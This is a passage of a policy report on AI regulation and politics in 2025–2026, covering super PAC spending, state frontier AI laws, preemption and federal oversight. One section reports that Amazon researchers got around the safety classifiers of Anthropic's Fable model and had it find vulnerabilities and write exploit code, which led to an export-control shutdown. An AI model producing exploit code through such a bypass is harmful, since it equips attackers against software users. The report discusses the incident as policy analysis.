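- *A speed limit.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work.
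- *Pacing.* An agency would set levels of capability that no model could pass without matching progress in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no figures.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He would let states go further than the federal law in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. For example, a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep another for its own decisions. Some critics want to go further, and two members of Congress have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

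On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The proposal includes no law, numerical limits or enforcer, so it is much less specific than Amodei's about who could stop a model.

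Many investors want lighter rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups, are among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future backs candidates who favour a single national approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The main dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Anthropic accepted preemption in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

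Brockman, another of Leading the Future's main donors, helped pay for its campaign for light rules and then signed a call for limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the limits are voluntary, but they make it hard to tell what OpenAI's own position is.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his argument, which is close to Stigler's, that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and inspectors but the makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 4 percent from one earning $500 million, and it would bankrupt a company earning $10 million.

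The arithmetic is sound, but Amodei's plan exempts small companies. The charge is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost with less revenue. Two parts of the plan fit poorly with a scheme to protect Anthropic. Keeping liability and stricter state laws would expose the company to further costs, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither proves that the company's motives are pure, since a leading company can withstand a short delay more easily than its rivals can. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that some accusations of capture seemed to serve the interests of the companies making them, and start-up investors do have an interest in defeating this plan.

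### The 2026 campaign

Leading the Future started in August 2025, and its rival Public First followed a few months later to elect candidates who favour stricter oversight. Both groups fit Olson's expectation that a few members pay most of the bill. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's advocacy arm had raised, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic forbade the group to spend its gift on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million.

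Wealth from AI reached politics, but not in proportion to who owned the compute. The biggest spenders on AI policy in the congressional races were investors, individual executives and a developer that rents rather than owns its chips. The companies with the most compute were less prominent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, donated to both parties through ordinary corporate PACs, and Meta put $65 million into super PACs for state elections.

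NDTV Profit gives the totals shortly after the November election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight | Light national rules |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59 percent) | 41 (85 percent) |

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, was running for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future about $8 million against him, and he lost. Leading the Future's early advertisements barely mentioned AI and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that contracts with the immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder was a donor to Leading the Future. Even if the advertisements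 caused his defeat, it is not evidence that voters rejected his views on AI.

### Why win rates mislead

A group can raise its win rate by backing people who would win anyway. To find out what its money did, one needs an estimate of each candidate's chances without it. If pᵢ is that chance for candidate *i*, the group's expected number of wins is

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

and its effect is the actual number of wins minus E.

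For illustration, if 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97 percent chance of winning without its spending and the other eight had even chances, the expected total would be 42.8 wins (38.8 + 4). Its 41 wins would then be nearly two fewer than expected. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had even chances, the expected total would be 8.5, and its ten wins would be 1.5 more than expected. Public First would have done better relative to expectations, despite its much lower win rate. But if the races were independent, luck alone would typically shift the two totals by about 1.8 and 2.1 wins, respectively, so neither result would show that the money had any effect. Luck matters even more in an election with a strong national swing, because races move together.

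Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In *Election results*, White examines 88 seats where super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had spent money in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of these seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side, because they spent more per seat where they lost.

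According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive general elections lost, including Republicans in North Carolina and Montana on whom it had spent more than $500,000 each. The most money went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the race, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

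Graham therefore did up to 25 points worse than Trump, but the AI money can't be blamed for all of that gap, because Democrats gained across the country and won both houses of Congress. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost and had more success with Democrats, so the candidates' party may explain these results better than which network supported them. A fairer test would compare Graham with Republican senators in similar states who had no help from the industry. Still, nearly $5 million was not enough to save Graham in a normally safe state.

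The Bores race has the opposite problem, since Public First may have spent so much because he was already in trouble. In that case heavy spending and defeat would go together even if the money helped. Bores lost, although the contest formula above would have given him a 65 percent chance, with $15 million on his side and $8 million on the other. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt tried to get around this problem by studying repeat congressional races between the same two candidates, and he found that campaign spending had very little effect on the result. Spending may matter more in primaries, because voters know less about the candidates and cannot choose by party. In a safe seat the primary also decides who goes to Congress, which makes it a sensible place to spend.

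### What the money bought

Donors to safe candidates may want influence over the winners rather than a change in who wins. The best test will be how those members vote after the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the early signs are mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, talks about preserving innovation, much as the group does. But Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, backed state AI laws after the group had spent over $2 million on him.

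Election spending can also frighten politicians it does not target. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC backed the winner in 52 of 61 races in 2024, about the same rate as Leading the Future's. The Los Angeles Times quotes a supporter of AI regulation who said that both parties feared a repeat. Illinois still enacted its frontier law the month after Bores's defeat, which suggests that his loss did not scare legislators there into dropping the bill. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

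Leading the Future also lost some of its own support over the Bores race. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he backed out after OpenAI's employees objected. In this case, the people who supply the talent limited what an executive did with his wealth. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash. It seems to have held back because voters had turned against the industry, which more money would not have fixed.

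The two networks' combined $117 million was about 0.015 percent of what the five largest data-centre companies were expected to invest in 2026. If money alone could buy influence, companies with so much at stake would probably have spent far more.

So far neither side has obtained the rules it wanted. Congress has not passed the single national framework that Leading the Future's donors sought, nor the binding law that Amodei proposes. VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for slower development. This is roughly what Becker's model predicts for a divided industry, but a stalemate does not suit both sides equally. A bill needs the House, the Senate and usually the president. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of agreeing, the bill would have a 34 percent chance of becoming law. If supporters secured one of the three, that would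 rise only to 49 percent, but if opponents blocked either chamber, it would fall to zero.

Companies and investors that prefer few federal rules therefore benefit from the deadlock, even though it leaves in place state laws they dislike. Their election spending cannot have caused the deadlock, because the United States already had no federal law on frontier AI before the first AI super PAC was formed. The spending could at most have helped prolong the deadlock, and there is no good evidence yet that it did.

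## Voters, parties and state legislatures in the United States

While Congress was deadlocked, state legislatures passed the only binding American statutes on frontier AI. Electoral competition can produce such laws if enough voters are so worried about AI that it could change their vote. A party must then expect to gain from proposing a rule, an ambitious legislator must write the bill and find a majority for it, and a governor or president must sign it. Any of these steps can fail, so public worry does not guarantee oversight.

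Many popular policies fail because few voters feel strongly about them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin cites figures showing that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Suppose one in 100 of the first group would change their vote over a bill to slow AI development, but half of the second group would. A candidate who backed the bill would gain 0.67 percent of the electorate and lose 1 percent, although the bill's supporters outnumber its opponents by more than 30 to one.

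### State laws before ChatGPT

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines why states adopted AI laws between 2018 and 2022. Of the 181 bills in the study, 27 became law. The bills covered subjects such as facial recognition, insurance and research partnerships. The data end three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study covers the politics of AI before frontier models became an issue.

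The researchers scored each state 0 for every year before it adopted its first AI law and 1 in the year it did, then removed it from the data. In a second version, states stayed in the data after their first law and could adopt more. A logistic regression estimated how the chance of adoption varied with economic and political conditions. The article's supplement, *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, adds an analysis of how far bills got, on a scale from 0 (no bill) to 4 (the governor's approval). Positive numbers in the last column mean bills got further.

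| Condition | Adopting an AI law | How far bills got: coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | Less likely | −0.387 (0.148) |
| Higher inflation | Less likely | −1.495 (0.408) |
| Larger share of the US economy | More likely, weak evidence | 0.322 (0.097) |
| Democrats control the whole state government | More likely, weak evidence | 0.834 (0.439) |
| Higher vote for Donald Trump | No clear link | −0.125 (0.054) |

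If the last column comes from an ordered logistic model, Democratic control more than doubles the odds that a bill gets further (e^0.834 ≈ 2.3). But the 95 percent confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from 0.97, which is practically no effect, to 5.4. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and adoption by neighbouring states had no clear link with adoption. Democratic control also had no clear link with whether legislators introduced AI bills.

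Parinandi and his co-authors suggest that lawmakers avoid AI bills in hard economic times because they fear looking indifferent to jobs. There are reasons to doubt this. They used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so their inflation result depends on comparing a handful of years. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short.

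None of the study's variables measures the local AI industry. The nearest is a state's share of the US economy, which the study includes partly because California and Texas have been centres of AI innovation. But that share mostly reflects population, and California would have a large economy without any AI companies. The study therefore cannot test the resource explanation. Leaving out the industry could also distort the results on party. Democrats control California and Washington, which have much of the industry, so the estimate for Democratic control may include some of the industry's effect.

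The researchers also collected more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators on 32 roll calls, nearly all of them on final passage. On bills that two coders classified as consumer protection, Democrats had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes and Republicans 84 percent. In a chamber of 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans, that would mean about 93 votes in favour, so the difference would rarely decide whether a bill passed. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, party made no clear difference. Final votes probably understate the conflict, because leaders tend to hold back bills that would lose. Over the period, the parties' votes diverged faster on AI than on other subjects.

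### How AI became a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 state legislators that began in December 2021. In it, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. These figures are rough because only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part.

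Jacobson and colleagues then studied how laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how a bill defines the problem, which policy tool it uses, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it belongs to.

Idaho's 2019 law covers software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the software was free of racial bias, and some legislators objected that no such bias existed. He dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to see how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Illinois, by contrast, added a provision about race to a law that already had support from both parties. The original 2019 law required employers to tell applicants when AI assessed their video interviews. A group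 of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

Legislators can also place a bill in the policy area where it has the best chance of passing, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote, but a 2022 bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes, partly because it covered schools as well as the police.

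Industry did not always oppose these laws. A trade association for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill, because its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail. AI developers were poorly organised by comparison, and only two witnesses opposed Colorado's facial recognition bill. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their study does not measure how many other bills failed because of party conflict.

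### What newer bills add

State legislatures considered far more AI bills after ChatGPT appeared. Langehennig (2025) counted AI bills in 43 states for the 2023–24 sessions in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*. Democratic legislatures with long sessions and large staffs, such as those of California and New York, tended to have the most. But Republican-controlled Texas ranked seventh, and Virginia, with a divided legislature and a small staff, ranked fifth.

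Few state AI laws restrict AI companies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33, in 12 states, regulated those who develop or deploy AI. Many of the rest funded training and research or set rules for the government's own use of AI, so counts of "AI bills" are a poor measure of oversight.

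Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, is the closest thing to a test of local industry's influence. Kim analysed more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to pass in states with more technology employment, and when the sponsor's party held both the legislature and the governorship. This gives some support to explanations based on local industry and on party politics. But technology employment includes many jobs unrelated to frontier AI, and a local industry may welcome bills that subsidise it.

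Kim also found that bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, while Parinandi and colleagues found that such states were more likely to adopt laws. Both findings can be true, because a state that passes 10 of 100 bills has more AI laws than one that passes two of four, but a much lower success rate.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was much stricter than its current one. SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat and former speaker of the US House. The Legislature passed it by a wide margin in August 2024.

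Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill a month later. His veto message objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. Democrats had the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, but the Legislature has not overridden a governor since about 1980.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

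SB 53 was weaker than the earlier bill because of bargaining over its content, in which the governor could veto any bill he disliked. The concentration of resources in California and the party in power had changed little between the two bills, and models had become more capable, which might have justified a stricter law. The result also fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that transparency rules are easier to pass than tougher controls.

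New York followed a similar course. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought most of the text into line with California's law, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law remained stricter in places, such as its requirement that developers report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

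In both states a Democratic governor weakened what a Democratic legislature had passed. A governor answers for the whole state's budget and economy, so governors may fear losing investment more than legislators from safe districts do. That would be structural power, but companies also lobbied both governors directly, and we can't tell from the outcome alone which kind of pressure mattered.

Legislators can use a frontier AI bill to raise their profile. Wiener launched a campaign for Congress less than a month after SB 53 became law. Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, also ran for Congress but lost his primary. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI law and then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These races suggest that ambitious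 politicians in both parties think the issue is worth championing, though they do not show whether voters rewarded or punished the bills.

### Why California went first

California acted first despite having a great deal to lose, and a comparison with other states helps to show why.

| State | Local AI industry | Party in control in 2026 | Frontier law by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Head offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Democratic | Yes |
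| New York | Large technology offices | Democratic | Yes |
| Illinois | Many data centres | Democratic | Yes |
| Washington | Head offices of Microsoft and Amazon | Democratic | No |
| Virginia | Largest concentration of data centres | Democratic | No |
| Texas | Several of the biggest data-centre projects | Republican | No |
| Utah | No leading frontier developer | Republican | No, a bill died in the state senate |

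Hosting the industry was neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to pass a frontier AI law. Illinois passed one although it has no leading frontier developer, while Washington state had none despite being home to two of the largest owners of compute. All three states with laws had Democratic governments, but so did Washington and Virginia, which had no such law.

Talent probably helps explain why California was first. Its legislators had people nearby who understood frontier models and wanted rules for them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, co-sponsored SB 1047. The legislature's long sessions and large staff also make it easier to write a technical law. California's market mattered too, because companies could not escape the law by moving their offices.

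The states that followed may have acted for different reasons. Once companies had to comply in California, a similar law elsewhere cost them little more, so they had less reason to fight it. New York's amendments reduced that cost further. Resources may therefore have influenced where the first law appeared, but its spread may have depended on copying and party control. This account is plausible, but three laws are too few to establish it.

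National politics interrupted that spread in Utah. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, used California's compute threshold and a similar revenue test. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it next session.

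### The fight over preemption

How a federal law preempts state laws matters as much as whether it does. A federal law that sets a ceiling displaces stricter state laws, while one that sets a floor displaces only weaker ones.

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI without setting federal rules instead. On July 1, 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn fell apart. A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed.

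President Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

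The threat of a lawsuit may lead a state to weaken a law without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. But Hayden points out that the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked for changes when he signed the original act, so the state might have weakened it even without the lawsuit.

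Several federal drafts followed in 2026:

- *March.* The White House published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- *June.* A draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected.
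- *July.* The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
- *November.* Trahan published an outline that turned this ceiling into a floor, so stricter state laws would survive.

The last change came 16 days after Democrats won the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the new version. The distribution of compute did not change with the election, but Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the House. This is some of the clearest evidence in American AI policy that an election changed a proposed institution, although the proposal is not yet law.

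Both sides of the preemption debate have a serious argument. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says companies face conflicting state rules, such as requirements to check users' ages and limits on collecting the information needed to do so. His association estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue, but this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Fiefia counters that Congress has not acted and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". State rules for frontier models conflict little so far because California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and revenue test, but the conflict could grow if the states amend their laws separately.

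### What voters said in November 2026

Concern about AI is widespread among voters in both parties. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Most Republican politicians in Washington have followed a president who opposes binding rules, so party positions do not always match what the parties' voters want.

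It is harder to tell whether AI decides votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But people can call many things a major factor when pollsters ask about each one separately. AI ranks lower when pollsters compare issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a pre-election survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

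The NBC question was also about data centres, and a voter may object to one because of electricity prices without having a view on how the government should test frontier models. Opposition to data centres does go with a negative view of AI, however. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters think AI does more harm than good, and those voters oppose a data centre in their community. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

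Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate 56 to 44. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result mainly to high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. The exit polls do not establish this, because they cannot show how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

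Politicians may act as if they had a mandate anyway. Winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned against data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026), and politicians in other states have probably noticed.

The state results are the best test yet of whether party control affects AI laws. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Those states' shares of the AI industry will hardly change in the next two years. If party control matters, they should pass stricter AI laws than they did before, and stricter than those of similar states where party control did not change. A new wave of dangerous incidents would push every state towards regulation, so comparing states is more informative than looking at the change within any one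 state.

### What Congress can do despite a veto

Trump promised on election night to veto bills from the Democratic Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Most bills also need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there.

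Winning over eleven Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, would be hard for a bill the president opposes, but perhaps not for every AI bill. Wiblin, who wants to slow AI development, thinks some measures could attract enough Republicans. His examples include tighter chip controls on China, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to secure models against theft. He doubts that a law strong enough to slow the companies down would get a two-thirds majority without another shocking incident.

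Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that are hard for the president to veto, such as the annual defence bill and government funding bills. Such a provision could pay for more federal staff to test models. The president can still threaten a veto to get it removed, so the outcome depends on who would take the blame for a shutdown or a delayed defence bill.

Congress can use some of its powers without the president's signature. The Senate can reject nominees for senior posts. Committees in both chambers can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and Democrats have promised to investigate chip exports and AI companies' safety incidents. Committees could require executives to answer under oath about tests that the companies never published. Congress has barely used its power to inspect frontier AI, and an election could change that without any change in who owns compute. But the scrutiny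 would last only as long as the majority behind it, and a committee cannot stop a model from being trained or released.

Rivalry within the party may also get in the way. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose creating one because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

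The simplest way for the new Democratic majority to use its power is to block bills. Any statute that displaces stricter state laws now needs Democratic votes in both chambers, so Democrats can protect the laws of California, New York and Illinois by withholding those votes. If the White House and the industry still want a single national standard, they will have to offer something in return, and the obvious concession is a binding federal law.

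## United States federal oversight, 2023 to 2026

Congress passed no law on frontier AI, so presidents and their officials set federal policy. They changed it repeatedly between 2023 and 2026, even though the United States had by far the largest share of the world's compute throughout.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the rules | Who could inspect | Who could stop a model | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
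| Biden's order, October 2023 | President and Commerce Department | Companies, which had to report their results | Only the developer | Yes, as a duty to report |
| After its revocation, January 2025 | Each company | Government testers, by agreement | Only the developer | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | President, then agencies together with developers | Government, for up to 30 days | Only the developer | No |
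| Export-control order, June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department, by letter | Government | Commerce Department | Yes, for one company |
| GPT-5.6 restriction, June 26, 2026 | Officials, by request | Government | Formally the developer, in practice the government | Not in law |
| Framework of August 2026 | Agencies, in secret | Government | Not public | Officially voluntary |
| Joint Commitment, September 29, 2026 | Companies and the White House | Auditors hired by the companies | Only the developer | "Morally" |

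### From mandatory reports to voluntary review

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, and did not let officials block a model's release.

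Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. According to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Trump counted the reporting duty among Biden's most "radical practices". Companies still let the government test models before release after the change of president. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reached several more agreements for such testing on May 5, 2026, according to EY.

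The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed Washington. The White House drafted an order asking developers to give the government access to such models up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026). On June 2 he signed a version that asked for 30 days.

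Under the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computer systems rather than a compute threshold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order had, because a benchmark can measure when a model becomes dangerous. But developers do not have to take part, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing.

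The 30 days also end earlier than most news reports implied, when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and the partners get the model before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with them. The government could keep it there indefinitely if the developer consents.

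### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

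Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The government then ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

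Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. In both versions, officials issued an order only after Anthropic had not done what they asked. Their letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

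The letter required Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials expected this and used export law to obtain a general ban. That is plausible, since officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models completely hours earlier.

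The danger of the bypass is disputed. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing unique to its new models. It tested eight older or weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. This bypass therefore probably added little danger. Officials may not have known that on June 12, and they could reasonably have feared that someone would find a worse one.

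They may also have had reasons other than the bypass. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Repairing Fable's safeguards would not have met that condition.

### The legal theory

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send one without first making a public rule, and had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach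 foreign military intelligence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that both fit poorly. The regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner and named no military use.

A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Under the rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access alone was not a release. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation.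 But the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner as an export, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and considers the authority plausible on its face. A model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign use, the government also had to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the point in dispute. Listing model weights as controlled items would have been simpler. Biden's Diffusion Rule had done that, but the Trump administration had abandoned the rule a year earlier.

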